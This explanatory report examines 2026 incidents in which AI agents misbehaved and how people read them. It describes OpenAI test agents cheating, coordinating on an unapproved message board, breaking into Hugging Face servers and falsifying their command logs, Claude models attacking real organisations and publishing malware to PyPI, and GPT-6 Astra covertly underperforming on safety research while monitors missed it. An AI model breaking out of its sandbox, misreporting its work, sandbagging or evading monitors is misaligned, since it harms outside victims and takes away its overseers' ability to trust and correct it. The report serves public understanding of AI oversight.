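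The same habit can hide what the people involved are doing. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender. Lavender is an Israeli military tool that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says analysts examine each target independently, but critics doubt how much the human review achieves. That dispute is about commanders, rules and the killing of civilians, while calling the tool Skynet makes it sound as though the machine chose the war.

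People who have absorbed the expert scenarios can make a different mistake and treat the absence of an attack as suspicious. A deceptive AI would behave well, but so would a safe one. Even Ben, who thinks a takeover would almost certainly stay hidden, had to lower his estimate slightly when he saw no attack. Seeing no attack could raise it only if he thought that was more likely during a takeover than without one. To learn more, he would need to look at behavior in which a safe AI and a deceptive one would probably differ, such as whether the AI acts differently when it thinks no one is watching.

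## How the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and interpreted

In 2026 AI systems broke into the computers of several real organisations, and one model did worse work on safety research without saying so. None of these systems declared hostility, and nobody has found evidence that any of them was preparing a takeover. The incidents are still useful to compare with the stories because they show how long people can take to notice an AI doing something its makers didn't intend, and how much they disagree about what the behaviour means.

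### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was about to release widely, and an internal research model. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret code called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Perhaps a third of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag.

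*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. The agents discovered they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied them with software, and about 1,200 of them came to use it as a message board.

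Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They could have submitted these for full marks, but they believed an automated grader would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Some thought private data on Hugging Face might show how the grader worked, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

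The agents made no threats or demands, but whether they hid is less clear. They described malicious uploads as routine tests, dodged automatic security scans and learned to falsify the records of their own commands. About 7% of the records contained false entries, though all the false entries investigators found were small experiments. When agents reasoned about falsifying records, they were trying to fool the imaginary grader. They seldom considered how to hide from people, and their message board was on OpenAI's own server.

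The agents didn't alert anyone either, and the investigators found at most six cases in which one even considered telling a human. One agent recognised that the attack went beyond its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

These findings about concealment are less certain than the basic facts. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, read most of them. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

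The attack doesn't closely resemble either kind of story. Like the copies of Sable, the agents worked together through a channel that nobody had approved, but they did it to pass a test. They were also clumsy, which is closer to the "sordid stumble" than to a treacherous turn. In early July, before the attack, agents had sent so much traffic through the software server that it crashed.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

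An AI incident is useful as a warning only if somebody understands it. The technical report OpenAI published in August lists several occasions when the company's staff saw part of what was happening.

| Date | What people saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the message board |
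| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the network, and staff traced this to a hacking test | On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The software server crashed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI replaced the server, fixed some flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
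| 19–20 July | A security tool detected agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised whose agents were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI discovered its role a week after the attack ended, while investigating something else. By then its agents could read 956 secrets on its systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

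No one stopped the attack at its height. Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some external process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of 15 states, saying that "multiple red flags" had come before the break-in. The letter's examples came from the news agency Reuters, which had reported that an agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters also reported that staff had found monitoring systems disconnected in some earlier tests and that employees struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced. It relied on unnamed sources and couldn't establish whether the notes or the disconnected monitors had anything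 to do with Hugging Face. The letter omits this caveat. But OpenAI later acknowledged in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, which supports the letter's general point.

The signals look more alarming in a list than they would have one at a time. An agent that probes a network during a hacking test is doing roughly what the test is for, and servers often crash. OpenAI had much of the evidence it needed, but nobody had put it together. Although a team had seen the message board in May, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know in early July that it existed or why it mattered.

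### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. The company started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In each, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed, and Anthropic couldn't immediately reach the third. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January.

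In all four incidents, Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had mistakenly left the internet connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company and stopped when it identified the company as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

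The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious program on PyPI, a public library of software. Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. PyPI's security systems removed the program after about an hour. In that time, 15 real computers ran it, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

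Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers it reached showed the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that nothing was real. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that it had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it carry on with its task. They also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it said.

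Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. But when the researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. They also tested an automated monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

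In most takeover stories, an AI either announces what it is doing or lies about it. Mythos 5 may not have been lying, but its explanation was wrong and would still have misled the system checking it. Anthropic is assessing its own products here, but it has given METR access to the records for an independent investigation.

### Worse work on safety research

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did poor work on safety research without saying so. Of the year's incidents, this was the most like the covert start of a takeover, though it involved no break-in. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks, describing the work either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in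 the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were almost the same in both versions.

Astra's poor work resembles Agent-4's sabotage in AI 2027, but it was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, whereas Agent-4 is protecting its own aims. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap grew during training, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

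Automated monitors mostly missed the problem. A single failed attempt looks much the same whether the AI is holding back or the task is hard, and the difference between 10% and 16% appears only when someone compares many attempts. The first sign of hidden preparation for a takeover might therefore be a puzzling statistic, found only if someone had a reason to collect the figures.

### Four ways to read one break-in

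People who worry about loss of control saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini (*OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that nobody had intended or supervised the attack and that it had done real harm. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". Some experts had long said that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979.

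Many security specialists saw the incident as a badly run test. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", because OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) agreed, writing that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She thought a kill switch would address the wrong problem, since the evidence pointed to a careless company rather than an overly powerful machine. She wanted Congress to require incident reports and independent audits, and to make companies liable for harm to others.

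OpenAI's technical report, published four weeks later, partly supports this argument and partly weakens it. The ignored alerts make the company look more careless than Klonick could have known. But the agents got out by finding flaws in the software server that its developer didn't know about, so OpenAI hadn't simply left them an obvious way out.

Others objected that the AI was only doing its task. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She thought people were mistaking a faulty reward for autonomy. Some evidence supports her view. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by unintended methods, in one case for copying a program the agent was supposed to recreate.

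Khlaaf's explanation is a good reason not to picture Skynet, but it doesn't show that the agents were doing what OpenAI wanted. They had been instructed to use only the intended flaw, and many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. The explanation is also compatible with the safety researchers' warning, because a faulty reward is one of the main ways developers could produce a misaligned AI.

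A fourth group dismissed the story as marketing. *A big week for AI denialism*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes a social media user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". It replies that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners, and that the company hadn't noticed for days. Hugging Face had also announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI admitted any involvement, which would be unusual for a planned advertisement.

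Klonick's complaint is subtler. She argues that OpenAI described its own failure in a way that made its models sound impressive, though she doesn't think it staged anything. Anthropic's disclosure met similar suspicion. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst summed up Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Companies have a motive to exaggerate, so it matters that outside investigators have seen OpenAI's records.

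Most of these readings could be true together. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that poor security can't be the whole explanation. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. All three had the same opportunity, so the difference must come from the models. The result may not apply to the real internet, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation.

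People who agreed that the attack was important drew opposite lessons from it. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed calls for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted AI with fewer restrictions. His staff had needed AI to analyse the attack while it was happening, but leading American models refused because requests to study an attack closely resemble requests to prepare one, so the staff had to use a Chinese model instead.

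### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted this kind of disagreement in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent and waited up to six minutes to see who would report it.

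Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. When a student sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it, only one in ten reported it. Among eight groups of three ordinary students, only three groups (38%) had anyone report it. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone should have done so in about 98% of the groups, since the chance of all three failing to report it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%.

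The students who did nothing told the researchers afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Each had looked at the others to see whether there was a problem, and the others looked calm because they were doing the same.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is valuable mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without worrying that they will look foolish. Smoke is often better evidence of a fire, but it doesn't remove that worry. He was writing about the arrival of AI with general human abilities, and he thought that no earlier event would make everyone agree it was close. The same argument could apply to an AI takeover, which many people might privately suspect while waiting for somebody else to say so.

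The events of 2026 only partly fit the fire alarm comparison. The OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May had seen a warning sign, but nothing suggests that they kept quiet to avoid embarrassment. A simpler explanation is that the news didn't reach the right people. After 21 July, many people were willing to raise the alarm in public, including members of Congress and 15 state attorneys general. But they couldn't agree on what they were warning about, so their warnings didn't make clear what people should do, as a fire alarm does.

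The experiment is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Only ten students sat with the researchers' accomplices, and they had six minutes to decide, while people have been arguing about AI for years. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues' (2011) review of later experiments found that the presence of others holds people back less when an emergency is clearly dangerous. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest where the danger is hardest to see, as in a gradual loss of control.

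### Whether people act on warning shots

A warning shot is an AI incident that does limited harm and that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out that calling an incident a warning shot is therefore a conclusion, not an observation. People can observe agents breaking into Hugging Face, but they have to infer that it foreshadows something worse. Because the harm is limited, someone can always call the incident a bug that the company has fixed. Anthropic reached both sorts of conclusion about the same three incidents within about two months.

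Yudkowsky and Soares also expect warnings to be unclear, and they argue that people need to prepare before one arrives to make good use of it. The response in Washington gives this some support. Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague presented the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had presumably been working on it beforehand. But a plan prepared in advance may not suit the event. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI laws don't cover companies' internal use of AI, where this attack began.

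*Warning shots: a theory*, a post from August 2026, replies that people can act without a disaster. In 1975, for example, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, although it hadn't yet harmed anyone. Their example is hopeful but not typical, because they were a small group who understood the technology and could change their own behaviour.

The American government also acted on AI before the Hugging Face attack. According to Kahn and Forlini, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed national security officials in April because it was so good at finding flaws in software. In June the government imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model after Amazon found a way around the related model's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone for about two weeks. Officials acted because of what the models could do, without waiting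 for an attack.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that regulators had now had several such moments. On this view, no single warning has to convince everyone because the warnings add up, but people may instead respond to each one separately. After July, OpenAI stopped using the research model and rebuilt its test environment, and Anthropic secured its exercises. These repairs were sensible, but they mostly prevent the same incidents from recurring, much as OpenBrain in AI 2027 fixes the faults it can see.

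### What the polls can show

Many Americans were worried about AI in autumn 2026, which suggests that films had not taught them to worry only once AI attacked openly. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought too slowly.

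These results are good evidence against a strong version of the claim that popular stories mislead people. Most Americans became concerned without a computer issuing an ultimatum. But the polls can't show what caused the concern. By the end of September, people had heard about Hugging Face, the Anthropic incidents and Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, and many had been worrying about their jobs for years. AP-NORC's question doesn't mention a takeover, so someone could answer "too fast" because of unemployment or electricity prices.

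Concern was also widespread well before July. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilisation. Quinnipiac's 73% is 12 percentage points higher, but that doesn't show that concern rose, because differences in question wording or in who was asked can produce a larger gap. A month before the Reuters/Ipsos poll, YouGov had found only 46% concerned that AI might end the human race, which is 15 points lower.

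To find out whether public concern about AI changed over the summer of 2026, pollsters would need to have asked similar groups the same question in June and August. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that the Hugging Face attack caused it. Pollsters could check whether concern rose most among people who had heard of the attack, but people who follow AI news may differ from everyone else in other ways.

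High concern might be partly due to the films. The break-in was the closest thing yet to an open attack by AI, and some people called the day they heard about it "Skynet Day". It may have frightened them because it looked like a scene they already knew. If so, a quieter incident, such as Astra's poor work on safety research, might not frighten them. The poll questions also didn't cover how people thought a takeover would begin. Someone who fears that an AI is already hiding its aims and someone who expects the next attack to be obvious could both tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.
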